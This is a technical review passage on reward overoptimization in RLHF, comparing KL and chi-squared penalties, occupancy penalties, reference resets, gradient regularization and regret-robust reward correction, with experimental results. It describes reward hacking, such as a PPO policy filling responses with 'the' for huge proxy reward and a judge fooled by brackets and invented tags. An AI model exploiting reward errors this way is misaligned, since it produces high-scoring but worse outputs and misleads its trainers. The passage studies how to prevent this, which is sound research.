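Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 2 7B. The distribution of scores looked roughly normal for the Pythia model on random tokens and for Starling on the Llama texts, but was ambiguous for Starling on random tokens.

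Random samples reveal little about the extreme tail, so the team also searched for token sequences that Starling scored as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from Llama and gain only 0.02 points of proxy reward. The heavy-tail theorem requires the reverse, a large gain in proxy reward for a small KL divergence.

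These measurements make catastrophic Goodhart unlikely for these two models on ordinary text, but they can't rule it out, since the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences. They also concern the tail of the whole proxy reward rather than the error alone. A light-tailed total suggests a light-tailed error, but heavy tails in utility and error could in principle cancel. The theorem only shows that bad policies exist at low KL, and whether training finds them depends on the algorithm.

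To see whether training could find one, the team ran PPO on an artificial heavy-tailed reward. They treated a reward model's score as true utility and added an error term that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The software adjusted the penalty to aim for a KL of 0.5. Early on, the policy wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later it wrote responses full of the word, and proxy reward passed a billion. The paper acknowledges that clipping large rewards would have prevented this.

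Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also observe that common open reward models look light-tailed on familiar prompts. They made the tails heavier by raising the size of each reward to a power of up to 10 while keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses, so best-of-n sampling would pick the same ones. But GRPO with a KL penalty became unstable, and gold reward no longer rose steadily with proxy reward. So the danger depends partly on how a developer scales the reward. Other penalties, including the chi-squared penalties of the next section, discourage large jumps in probability more strongly.

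### Which Goodhart effect produces the peak?

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law into several mechanisms, two of which matter most here. *Regressional* Goodhart is selection for independent noise in the proxy reward. *Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the reward model fails on responses unlike those it was trained on.

Gao and colleagues use these mechanisms to explain their fitted constants. They attribute the difference between *a* and the slope of the proxy curve to noise, which makes gold reward rise more slowly than proxy reward. They attribute *b* mostly to extremal error, because *b* produces the decline in gold reward. If that is right, the fall in *b* with reward model size means that larger reward models score unfamiliar responses more accurately.

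This interpretation is reasonable for best-of-n, where a is the slope of the gold curve at the start. It is less secure for reinforcement learning, because the reinforcement learning formula has no finite slope at the start, and measuring KL in bits instead of nats would move part of b into a.

Regressional error can't make gold reward fall if utility and noise are both normal, so the observed peak needs another cause. That cause could be extremal error, some other dependence between error and quality, or independent error with heavy tails, which produced a peak in the best-of-n simulation. Kwa and colleagues think dependence is the most likely explanation of the 2022 curves because the open reward models they measured were light-tailed, but they note that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails.

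We can't use the penalty's ineffectiveness to choose between these explanations. In the idealised setting with one adjustable number per response, penalised and stopped runs pass through the same policies whatever the gold reward is. Their gold curves would therefore overlap whether the error were extremal or independent noise, and even if the reward model were perfect.

How far gold reward eventually falls is more informative. If the error is independent of quality, better responses are more likely to score highly. If training also favours responses only according to their proxy reward, average quality can't fall below its starting level, however heavy the tails of the error. In the GSM8K experiment with a language model as judge, the 1.5B model's accuracy without regularisation ended far below its starting level. Independent noise alone can't explain this, so either the judge's errors favoured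 wrong answers, or training damaged the policy in ways that the judge's scores didn't reward.

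## Does measuring the distance differently change the frontier?

In the idealised setting, changing β and stopping earlier both select a policy from the same path of exponential tilts. Measuring distance differently can produce policies off that path. The usual reason for trying this is that a KL penalty stays small when a policy shifts probability onto responses that the reference policy almost never gives, even though the reward model has the least data on those responses. A measure that penalises such shifts more heavily changes which responses gain probability, so it could raise gold reward at a given KL.

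### Making rare responses expensive

The best-known alternative is the chi-squared divergence. For one prompt,

χ² = Σ π(y) × ( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − 1.

KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, whereas chi-squared averages the ratio itself.

| Change in one response's probability | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| From one in a million to one in a hundred | 0.08 | 100 |

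The policy in the second row is less than a quarter as far from the reference policy as the one in the first row when measured by KL, but more than 150 times as far when measured by chi-squared. A chi-squared penalty would also be large for the policies in the heavy-tail theorem, because their chi-squared divergence grows while their KL shrinks to zero.

A penalty of (λ/2) × χ², where λ sets its strength, leads to the policy

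π(y) = π_ref(y) × ( r(y) − c ) / λ,

with zero probability wherever this is negative. The constant c makes the probabilities add up to one. A response's probability now grows in proportion to its reward above c, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially with reward.

In the earlier example with four responses, the reward model badly overrates D, which the reference policy produces 1% of the time. We can use this example to compare the two penalties at equal KL.

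| KL (nats) | Penalty | Probability of D | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | KL, β = 1.5 | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 0.22 | Chi-squared, λ = 1.22 | 0.04 | 1.30 | 1.08 |
| 0.595 | KL, β = 1 | 0.17 | 1.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.595 | Chi-squared, λ = 0.78 | 0.05 | 1.62 | 1.31 |

The chi-squared penalty raises the gold frontier here. It lowers the proxy frontier because the tilt has the highest possible proxy reward at any given KL. Gold reward still peaks and then falls, but it peaks at 1.45, at 1.66 nats, compared with 0.89 under the KL penalty. Stopping an idealised unpenalised run early can't produce these policies.

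The chi-squared penalty helps when the reward model overrates rare responses and hurts when it scores them accurately. If D really were worth 4, gold and proxy reward would be the same, and the penalty would lower both at every KL.

### What a fair test looks like

The coefficients of different penalties are not comparable. A KL penalty with β = 0.05 and a chi-squared penalty with λ = 0.05 give the same weight to different quantities, so comparing them at equal coefficients partly measures which penalty is stronger.

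Plotting gold reward against KL for both methods avoids this, but harmless changes, such as always opening with the same greeting, also increase KL, so the comparison favours methods that make few of them. Chi-squared is difficult to use instead because it is hard to estimate from samples. In the table's one-in-a-million example, a sample of 50 responses would miss the important response about 60% of the time, and the estimate would then be near zero instead of 100.

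Changing the distance measure only moves points sideways, so the gold peak stays at the same height. The earlier test against the best checkpoint of an unpenalised run therefore still works, as long as it uses each penalty's highest gold reward over all coefficients and checkpoints. A plot against KL can then show how the curves differ before the peak.

### Reward error and chi-squared divergence

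Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, give a theoretical reason to prefer chi-squared. Let e(y) be the reward model's error on a response, and let ε² be the average of e(y)² over the reference policy's responses. (Strictly, the errors concern differences in reward between two responses, since the comparisons reveal nothing else.) The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

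average |e| under π = Σ π_ref(y) × ( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) × |e(y)| ≤ √(1 + χ²) × ε.

Chi-squared divergence thus limits how much less accurate the reward model can be on the new policy's responses. A small KL gives no such protection. Suppose the reward model is wrong by 100 points on a one-in-a-million response and exact on everything else, so that ε is 0.1. A policy that gives this response 1% of the time has a KL of only 0.08 nats, but its average error is 1 point, which almost equals the chi-squared bound.

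The penalty can cancel this error. For any positive λ,

√(1 + χ²) × ε ≤ ε + (λ/2) × χ² + ε²/(2λ).

Subtracting (λ/2) × χ² from the estimated reward removes the only term that grows with distance. With ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, the penalised objective can overestimate a policy's true reward by at most 0.15 points, however far the policy has moved, so the reward model's mistakes can no longer raise the objective much during training.

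However, the penalty also undervalues good policies far from the reference policy. Huang and colleagues balance the two effects in their guarantee. If λ suits a comparison policy with divergence χ²*, then with n human comparisons the trained policy's true reward falls short of the comparison policy's by at most a constant times √((1 + χ²*)/n). The known guarantees for plain KL-regularised methods depend instead on the worst-covered policy that training might choose.

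The guarantee assumes that the comparisons are between responses sampled from the reference policy, that the usual formula converts true rewards to preference probabilities, and that the model can represent the best penalised policy. Rewards must be bounded, and the constant in the guarantee grows exponentially with their range. The best λ depends on unknown quantities. The paper also proves that no algorithm can achieve this kind of guarantee if preferences needn't follow from a single reward for each response.

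For long responses, the guarantee is also weak at the distances common in practice. Chi-squared divergence is always at least exp(KL) − 1, so at 10 nats it is above 22,000, and the guarantee allows a shortfall about 150 times as large as for a policy at the reference. The summarisation policies of Stiennon and colleagues ended between 3.8 and 19 nats. The theory supports a chi-squared penalty mainly for choosing better among policies near the reference.

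In an example from the paper, half of the reference policy's responses are a safe answer worth 0.5. Two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. All other responses are worth 0. With n = 1,000, there is a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the reward model may then score the worthless one as if it were the good one.

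If that happens, a KL penalty with β = 0.05 makes the policy give the worthless response 96% of the time. Even with the best β, around 0.15, the policy scores 0.03 points below one that always gives the safe answer. Early stopping of an idealised run could not reduce that gap, because each stopping time on the tilt path matches some β. Huang and colleagues' penalty, which adds KL to half the chi-squared divergence, reduces the gap to 0.003 points with a coefficient of 0.05.

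### A test on summaries

Huang and colleagues implemented the penalty in χPO, a one-line change to direct preference optimization (DPO) that replaces the log-ratio of each response in DPO's loss with the ratio plus the log-ratio. They kept the log-ratio because a chi-squared penalty alone can set probabilities to zero, which breaks the substitution DPO uses to remove the reward model.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the coefficient is 0.05, the best policy under the combined penalty can make a response at most 21 times as likely as before. Under KL alone the limit is exp(20), or about 485 million.

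The experiments used a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on the Reddit summarisation data, and GPT-4o judged its summaries against a baseline. The table gives win rates at the end of training, averaged over three seeds.

| Coefficient | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
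| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO tolerates a weak penalty and long training much better than DPO. But the best results of the two methods differ by only 0.7 points, well within the standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1. A developer who trained DPO for a single pass would have lost little or nothing.

The paper also tracks win rate and KL over two passes of training. DPO's win rate peaked after about half a pass and then declined, while χPO's kept improving before levelling off. With the same coefficient, χPO also had a much lower KL than DPO. The paper plots both quantities against training steps rather than against each other, so the experiment doesn't compare gold frontiers at matched distance. A stronger penalty that slowed movement along the same frontier would produce much the same pattern.

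### Penalising where a policy ends up

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach the chi-squared divergence by another route. They assume only that proxy and gold reward have a positive correlation ρ under the reference policy. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 there. The quantity "proxy − ρ × gold" then has variance 1 − ρ², and moving to another policy can change its average by at most √((1 − ρ²) × χ²). Rearranging gives

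gain in gold ≥ (1/ρ) × [ gain in proxy − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²) ].

In the four-response example, ρ is 0.74. For the chi-squared policy at 0.22 nats, the bound guarantees a gain in gold reward of at least 0.25 in the original units, and the actual gain is 0.42. The bound suggests penalising the square root of the chi-squared divergence, less strongly when the correlation is higher. It doesn't guarantee that any policy improves on the reference.

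Laidlaw and colleagues' second change is to have the penalty compare policies' occupancy measures instead of their action probabilities. In a task with many steps, a policy's *occupancy measure* is the distribution of situations and actions it encounters. Small changes in action can add up to a large change in occupancy. In one of their simulations, a policy controls insulin for a diabetic patient, and the proxy reward takes the cost of insulin into account. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time keeps its action probabilities close to those of the reference policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. They prove that, in general, a penalty on action probabilities can't provide a guarantee like the one above.

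Occupancy has no simple formula in most environments, so they trained a second network to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. Its output estimates the log-ratio of the two policies' occupancies, which they used to adjust the reward in PPO. The table shows median gold reward over five seeds at the best coefficient for each penalty, with the traffic and glucose figures in thousands.

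| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | χ², actions | KL, occupancy | χ², occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

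In glucose control, penalising occupancy instead of actions made a very large difference, while choosing chi-squared over KL made very little. Chi-squared had a large advantage only in the tomato grid. Staying near the reference policy was unusually helpful there, because the team had trained that policy on the gold reward and then added random actions. In the pandemic simulation, a KL penalty on situations alone did best, at −10.24, compared with −10.68 for the corresponding chi-squared penalty.

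These are all final scores. The unpenalised policies ended far below the reference policy, so keeping the reference policy unchanged would also have beaten them. The comparison shows that occupancy penalties can outperform action penalties, but it doesn't include early stopping.

### The language-model comparison

For a language model that gives one response per prompt, the two kinds of penalty are the same, because the policy doesn't affect which prompts it receives. Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment therefore compares only chi-squared with KL. They expect the two kinds of penalty to differ for models that hold long conversations or use tools.

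They used the 1.4-billion-parameter initial policy from the replication by Coste and colleagues, a 70-million-parameter proxy and an 8-billion-parameter gold model. They tried nine coefficients for each penalty, and the table shows the middle seven. Training without a penalty lowered the gold reward from the initial policy's 16.37 to 9.16.

| Coefficient | Gold reward, chi-squared | Gold reward, KL |
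|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 14.05 | 9.48 |
| 0.0008 | 16.94 | 8.84 |
| 0.0025 | 16.84 | 14.22 |
| 0.008 | 16.71 | 12.73 |
| 0.025 | 16.59 | 16.81 |
| 0.08 | 16.43 | 16.52 |
| 0.25 | 16.22 | 16.33 |

The best chi-squared result is 0.13 points above the best KL result, a gap of about half the standard deviation across the KL seeds. The chi-squared penalty was easier to tune, since five coefficients spanning a hundredfold range improved on the initial policy, compared with two for KL. It was also more reliable across seeds. With GPT-4o mini as judge, the median win rate against the initial policy was 52.8% for chi-squared and 51.5% for KL, but the lowest of the five KL seeds had a win rate of 11.9%, compared with 52.0% for the lowest chi-squared seed.

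The KL baseline may have been weaker than the usual one. The team added the penalty to PPO's loss as the log-ratio plus the inverse ratio minus 1, computed on sampled responses. This estimate averages to the right KL, but if the optimiser holds the samples fixed, it follows the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π). For the response that rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, the reversed divergence is 0.01 nats instead of 0.08. The experiment may overstate the advantage over the KL penalty used in 2022.

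The paper plots gold reward against the coefficient, not against KL, so it can't show whether chi-squared raised the gold frontier or whether a well-chosen checkpoint of the unpenalised run would have matched 16.94.

### Staying where the reward model has data

Both chi-squared methods measure distance from the reference policy, which is only a stand-in for the data the reward model learned from. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) model that data directly in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. Their reward model also learns to predict the next token of the responses in its training set. The method treats a token in the policy's response as unsupported if the reward model gives it a probability below about one in 10,000.

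During PPO, the method trains the value function to assign a fixed low value to text that follows an unsupported token, so the policy learns to avoid such tokens. The values are unchanged for a policy that uses only supported tokens. Raising a supported token's probability from 0.001 to 1 therefore incurs no penalty, although it adds 6.9 nats of KL. The paper proves that if the values and the set of supported tokens are exact, training converges to the policy with the highest proxy reward among those that use only supported tokens.

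To check whether support predicts accuracy, the team paired responses from three PPO runs with the initial policy's responses to the same prompts. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of pairs when the PPO response had only supported tokens, and on 58% to 62% when it had unsupported ones. The stage of training may explain part of the drop, because unsupported responses became more common as the policies moved further from the initial policy. The method also doesn't correct the reward model's errors on responses made of supported tokens, such as padded responses that it overrates.

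The main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter policy, trained against proxies of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter gold model. Behaviour-supported optimisation reached a higher gold reward than plain PPO, a KL penalty, two kinds of reward-model ensemble and a method that caps the proxy reward.

Dai and colleagues also compared their new method with several KL coefficients by distance, which neither chi-squared paper did. Under the KL penalties, gold reward rose consistently only near the initial policy, and overoptimization began at shorter KL distances, while the new method still avoided it at longer ones. This is direct evidence of a different gold frontier, although their account is qualitative and doesn't give the size of the gap at equal KL. The published algorithm also keeps an ordinary KL term, but the KL-only runs suggest that this term alone would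 not have prevented the decline.

A smaller experiment comes closer to a best-checkpoint test. The team trained a reward model on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and had GPT-4o compare checkpoints from steps 79 and 158. Against the initial policy, plain PPO had a win rate of 50.8% at step 79 and 46.8% at step 158. The behaviour-supported policy from step 158 beat PPO's step-79 checkpoint in 60.5% of comparisons, so stopping PPO at step 79 would not have closed the gap. However, PPO could easily have peaked before step 79 or between the two checkpoints, where the experiment did not test it.

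## Does moving the reference policy or correcting the reward change the frontier?

The penalties compared so far measure distance from a fixed reference policy, but a developer can also move the reference during training. In a *reference reset*, the current policy becomes the new reference every few hundred steps. The KL penalty drops to zero at each reset, so the policy can move further. Researchers first used resets in long training runs on reasoning problems, where the KL term had begun to outweigh the reward.

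### What resets should do in theory

Suppose training converges before each reset. Each round then tilts the latest reference policy by the proxy reward:

π₁(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp( r(y)/β )

π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) = π_ref(y) × exp( 2 × r(y)/β )

π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp( k × r(y)/β )

After k rounds, the policy is the same as the optimum of a single run with coefficient β/k. In the earlier example with four responses, the gold reward is 0.82 after one round with β = 3, 0.89 after two and 0.78 after three. Single runs with β = 3, 1.5 and 1 end at the same three policies.

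By this reasoning, choosing the number of rounds is another way to choose a point on the tilt path, and resetting the reference can't raise the gold frontier. Idealised training without a penalty is the limiting case, where the reference moves after every update.

### The test on summaries

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tests this prediction on the Reddit summarisation task. An 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward and labelled 278,496 comparisons for training the proxies. The researchers trained the policies with GRPO, normally resetting the reference every 200 steps, and tuned β separately for each method. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, they tried values from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets.

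The table shows how often the gold model preferred a policy's summary to the one in the dataset. It includes DPO with and without resets.

| Model | Initial policy | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
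| Qwen 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets raised GRPO's win rate by 8 to 16 points for three of the four models and made no real difference for the fourth. The smaller Pythia model with resets beat the larger one without them.

The team also plotted gold reward against KL from the initial policy for Pythia 1B, and no fixed coefficient matched the resets. Comparing at equal KL should, if anything, favour the fixed reference, because a penalty measured from the initial policy keeps discouraging changes that add KL without adding reward. After a reset, the penalty no longer applies to any such changes the policy has already made.

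The prediction was more accurate for proxy reward than for gold reward. The paper compares a run with β = 0.3 and resets to a run with β = 0.06 and a fixed reference, which should match after five rounds. At step 1,200, their proxy rewards were similar, but gold reward was much higher with resets. (Six rounds of 200 steps had finished by then, so the equivalent coefficient is 0.05, a small difference.) In the 2022 experiments, by contrast, runs with and without a penalty had the same gold reward at equal KL but different proxy rewards.

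If both runs had converged to the same tilt, they would also have had the same gold reward. Their gold rewards differed, so at least one run must have ended at a different policy. Their similar proxy rewards are only weak support for the identity, because many policies earn the same proxy reward.

The way the team applied the penalty may partly explain this. They put the KL estimate in the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward, as Laidlaw and colleagues did for their KL baseline. If the estimate's gradient is also the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), the best policy in each round is not an exponential tilt, so two rounds with β would differ from one round with β/2 even at convergence.

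### Lowering the coefficient instead

If resets helped only by weakening the penalty, lowering β during training should work equally well. The team tested this by keeping the initial policy as the reference and setting the coefficient to β/i in round i. Each round has the same optimum as the corresponding round with resets, provided the earlier rounds converged.

The schedule clearly improved on a fixed β but didn't match resets. Some of the benefit of resets therefore came from weakening the penalty gradually, without moving the reference. The paper attributes the rest to the penalty after a reset keeping the policy near the region found in the previous round, where the reward model was accurate, while a scheduled penalty still pulls the policy towards its initial state.

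The summarisation experiment has no unpenalised run, so it doesn't compare resets with early stopping directly. If penalised and stopped runs share a gold frontier, as they seemed to in 2022, resets would beat both. But on AlpacaFarm, where every run stopped early, resets beat a fixed reference by only half a point for one model size and did worse for the other two, possibly because training ended too soon. At 200 steps per round, the 500-step limit on two of those model sizes allowed at most two resets. On the summaries, longer rounds generally gave more gold reward at the same KL but took more compute.

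Resets made little difference to DPO in the table. The paper suggests that this is because DPO has no reward model, so there are no reward model errors for resets to help it avoid. However, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) report significant gains from updating DPO's reference policy in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, where they trained a Llama 3 model and tested it on two benchmarks for general-purpose assistants. Both results can be right because the tasks and models differ, but resets can apparently help without a separate reward model.

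### Flat optima and accurate rewards

The paper attributes the advantage of resets to the shape of the reward around the trained policy. An optimum is *flat* if small changes to the policy's parameters barely lower the expected proxy reward, and *sharp* if they lower it a lot. The paper claims that reward hacking often means finding a sharp optimum, as with the brackets and invented tags that misled the GSM8K judge.

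Resets are supposed to help because stochastic gradient descent is known to favour flat optima. Its finite steps act somewhat like a penalty on the squared size of the gradient. In the experiments, the gradient shrank only after proxy reward had stopped rising, so the team trained well past that point before each reset, and the next round started from a flatter region.

The theoretical argument starts from a policy whose responses are points in a continuous space, normally distributed around an average response that depends on the parameters. Suppose moving this average by a distance D in any direction lowers expected proxy reward by at most L, and the slope of the reward changes by at most h per unit of distance. Moving straight downhill by D lowers the reward by at least D × slope − hD²/2. Since it can fall by no more than L,

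slope ≤ L/D + hD/2.

A wide, flat optimum therefore cannot have a steep slope at its centre. If we also allow for the policy's randomness, large jumps in proxy reward between nearby responses become unlikely.

The next step treats such jumps as mistakes. Assume that the true reward of two nearby responses can differ by at most m. If the reward model separates them by more than K, and K is greater than m, it must be wrong about the pair. Its average loss on the policy's responses then exceeds the loss of the true reward by at least

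2 × ( σ(K) − σ(m) )² × probability of such a pair,

where σ converts a score difference into a preference probability. With K = 3, m = 0.5 and one pair in ten affected, the excess is at least 0.02.

This proves that sharp errors make a reward model less accurate, but not that a reward model is accurate wherever its scores are flat. The paper acknowledges that an optimum can be flat and wrong, in which case favouring flatness could cause reward hacking. The team did not see this happen and knew of no reward with such an optimum. A reward model that overrates nearly all long answers might be an example, since small changes to a padded answer would leave its score high.

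The argument also makes the strong assumption that responses are continuous. Language models choose discrete tokens, so the argument requires a measure of distance between texts under which the true reward changes smoothly. Distance in meaning is a natural candidate, but the paper notes that it can fail for mathematics, where only one answer may be correct. Changing a single digit can make a right answer wrong, and an accurate reward model's scores should then jump.

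### Evidence for the flatness account

To test this explanation, the team tracked a Pythia 1B run with resets. They estimated sharpness by perturbing the parameters in 32 random ways and recording the largest fall in proxy reward. They also measured the reward model's loss on the policy's current responses, using labels from the gold model.

In each round, the gradient first spiked while proxy reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient, the sharpness and the reward model's loss all fell. This pattern fits the account, but the three quantities could fall together because they all depend on how far each round has progressed. The theorem also concerns how much the reward model's loss exceeds the true reward's loss, while the experiment tracked the whole loss, which depends in part on how easily the sampled responses can be told apart.

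Explicit gradient regularization allows a better test, because it changes the size of the gradient directly. The method computes the gradient g₁ of the training loss, shifts the parameters by ε × g₁, and computes a second gradient g₂ there. It then updates the original parameters using

g₁ + γ × ( g₂ − g₁ )/ε,

where γ sets the strength of the regularisation and ε is a small number, 0.001 in these experiments. The second term approximates the gradient of half the squared gradient size. In one mathematics experiment, this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when generating the responses takes 7.4 seconds.

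On the summarisation task, stronger regularisation of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy lowered the reward model's loss on that policy's responses. At high strengths, the loss fell below its value before training, which didn't happen with a KL penalty or resets. This supports the link between small gradients and accurate rewards.

But accuracy on the policy's own responses doesn't guarantee a better policy. In a single-seed ablation with Pythia 1B on the same task, gradient regularization reached a win rate of 58.4% at the best of four strengths. A tuned KL penalty had reached 62.2% and resets 78.1%. The ablation may have trained for fewer steps, and resets need many. Even so, if resets worked only because of flatness, regularizing the gradient directly should have come closer to their win rate. The summarization results are strong evidence that resets can raise the gold frontier, but much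 weaker evidence about why they do.

### Returning the policy towards its start

Reference resets move the reference to the current policy. Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, instead move the policy back. During training, their method keeps a running average of the policy's weights, which lags behind the current weights. At regular intervals, it replaces the policy with this average and restarts the average from the initial weights.

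Suppose one weight starts at 0 and has reached 1.0 by the first reset, when its running average is 0.6. The reset moves the weight back to 0.6 and the average back to 0, and training continues from there. The value function isn't reset, so training doesn't restart with poor estimates of the expected reward.

An averaged policy need not match any checkpoint from the run. The same was true of the image generators that Clark and colleagues scaled back towards their initial weights. Elastic resets can therefore reach policies that early stopping can't, although these policies may not be better.

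The experiments plot each method's performance against its drift, which is the loss of abilities the model had before. One task was pivot translation, where one model translates into an intermediate language and another translates the result into the final language. Training for the final translation can degrade the intermediate text. The other task was training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write positive film reviews. Noukhovitch and colleagues report that Elastic Reset beat all the baselines on both tasks and had a better trade-off between performance and drift throughout.

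Comparing the policies over a range of drift, as done here, is much more informative than comparing only the final ones. However, the review task rewards positive sentiment, so more reward at the same drift doesn't show that people would prefer the reviews. The result is closer to a higher proxy frontier than to a higher gold one. Scoring the reviews' quality with a separate gold model would show whether the method also reduces overoptimization.

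### Correcting the reward instead of limiting movement

Both kinds of reset still maximise the original proxy reward. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) argue that this is the real problem. A KL penalty amounts to maximising the proxy reward within a limited distance of the initial policy. They argue that the penalty, which they call a "last-resort hedge", limits the damage a faulty reward can do but doesn't repair the reward.

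The argument is sound but incomplete. In the four-response example, no choice of β could make up for the reward model's error on D. But a better reward requires information about where the current one is wrong, and Wang and colleagues' method hedges against possible errors without collecting that information during training.

The method allows the true reward for each prompt to differ from the proxy by a total of δ across all responses. Wang and colleagues minimise worst-case *regret*, the difference between the policy's reward and the reward of the best policy for the same true reward. A standard robust approach would instead maximise the worst-case reward.

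For a given policy, the greatest regret comes from adding all of δ to the true reward of one response y. A policy that always gives y would then earn r(y) + δ, while the current policy earns its average proxy reward plus δ × π(y). Hence

worst-case regret = max over y of [ r(y) − average r + δ × ( 1 − π(y) ) ].

The expression is largest for responses that score well but are rare under the current policy. Minimising it spreads probability over several high-scoring responses and gives the most to the top one. As δ grows, the policy approaches an equal split among all responses.

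Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks every response correctly, minimising regret gives at least as much true reward as maximising worst-case reward. This can fail if the ranking is wrong. In the four-response example, the reward model overrates D by 6 points and scores everything else exactly, so δ = 6 is just large enough to include the true rewards. Minimising regret then gives D a probability of 0.61, for a gold reward of −0.56. Maximising worst-case reward splits probability equally between B, C and D, for a gold reward of 0.33. The initial policy has a higher gold reward than either, at 0.66.

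Both solutions do badly because neither formula contains the reference policy, so neither accounts for D being rare to begin with or for the reward model being less reliable on rare responses. Practical training starts from the initial policy and moves away in small steps. It may therefore pass through much better policies before approaching these solutions, which makes the stopping point important again.

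### How the corrected reward performed

A training run can't search every possible response for the one that causes the most regret, so the practical algorithm samples a group of responses and adds a bonus to their proxy rewards before an otherwise ordinary GRPO update. A hard version gives the whole bonus to the response that best combines high proxy reward with low probability, while a soft version spreads it over the group.

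The best version also increases δ in proportion to KL from the initial policy. Wang and colleagues justify this with an inequality that holds for any positive λ:

average |error| under π ≤ ( KL + log of the average of exp( λ × |error| ) under π_ref ) / λ.

The last term doesn't depend on the trained policy, so the limit on the reward model's average error rises with KL. KL therefore determines how strongly the method hedges, even though the objective has no KL penalty.

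In the main experiment, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answered prompts from a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. The proxy reward model had 184 million parameters, and a separate, larger reward model provided the gold reward. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of 5,000 held-out pairs. The table shows each method's highest gain in gold reward over the initial policy, averaged over five seeds.

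| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at the peak | KL at the peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| Ensemble, average score | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Ensemble, uncertainty-weighted | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| Behaviour-supported optimisation | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42.2 |
| Information-theoretic reward model | 0.87 | 2.90 | 44.7 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
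| Worst-case regret, hard bonus | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Worst-case regret, soft bonus and growing δ | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |

The table compares peaks, so it shows what each method could achieve with perfectly timed early stopping. The soft regret method beat GRPO by 0.16 points and PPO by 0.23. If the result holds up, correcting the reward gives better policies than stopping an uncorrected run at its best checkpoint.

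Every other safeguard in the table did worse than plain PPO, including ensembles and behaviour-supported optimisation, which had looked better in earlier experiments. Much of the evidence for ensembles came from the ends of runs rather than their peaks. The different result here may also reflect different reward models or less tuning of the competing methods.

Wang and colleagues also tuned the winning method, trying twenty combinations of settings for the soft version with a growing δ, so some of its lead could come from selecting the best. The hard version, which translates the theory more directly, did slightly worse than PPO and GRPO. The practical adjustments therefore seem to account for much of the gain, and the theory alone is not a good reason to expect it.

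The benchmark does not include a KL-penalised run, although the argument for the method is largely about the shortcomings of a KL limit. The unpenalised peaks are a reasonable substitute if penalised and stopped runs share a gold frontier. If they don't, as the AlpacaFarm results suggest for GRPO, a tuned penalty could have narrowed or closed the 0.16-point gap. The corrected runs still needed a stopping rule because, as Wang and colleagues note, all the methods can deteriorate once the policy moves too far.

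The team repeated the comparison with a worse proxy and a better one. With a proxy that agreed with the gold model on only 73.6% of pairs, overoptimization was stronger and the methods' gold curves separated more. When agreement rose to 95.2%, the curves moved close together and the correction's advantage became less visible. The main experiment used the 73.6% proxy after further training on 20,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. That training improved the reward itself by adding information about which responses were better.

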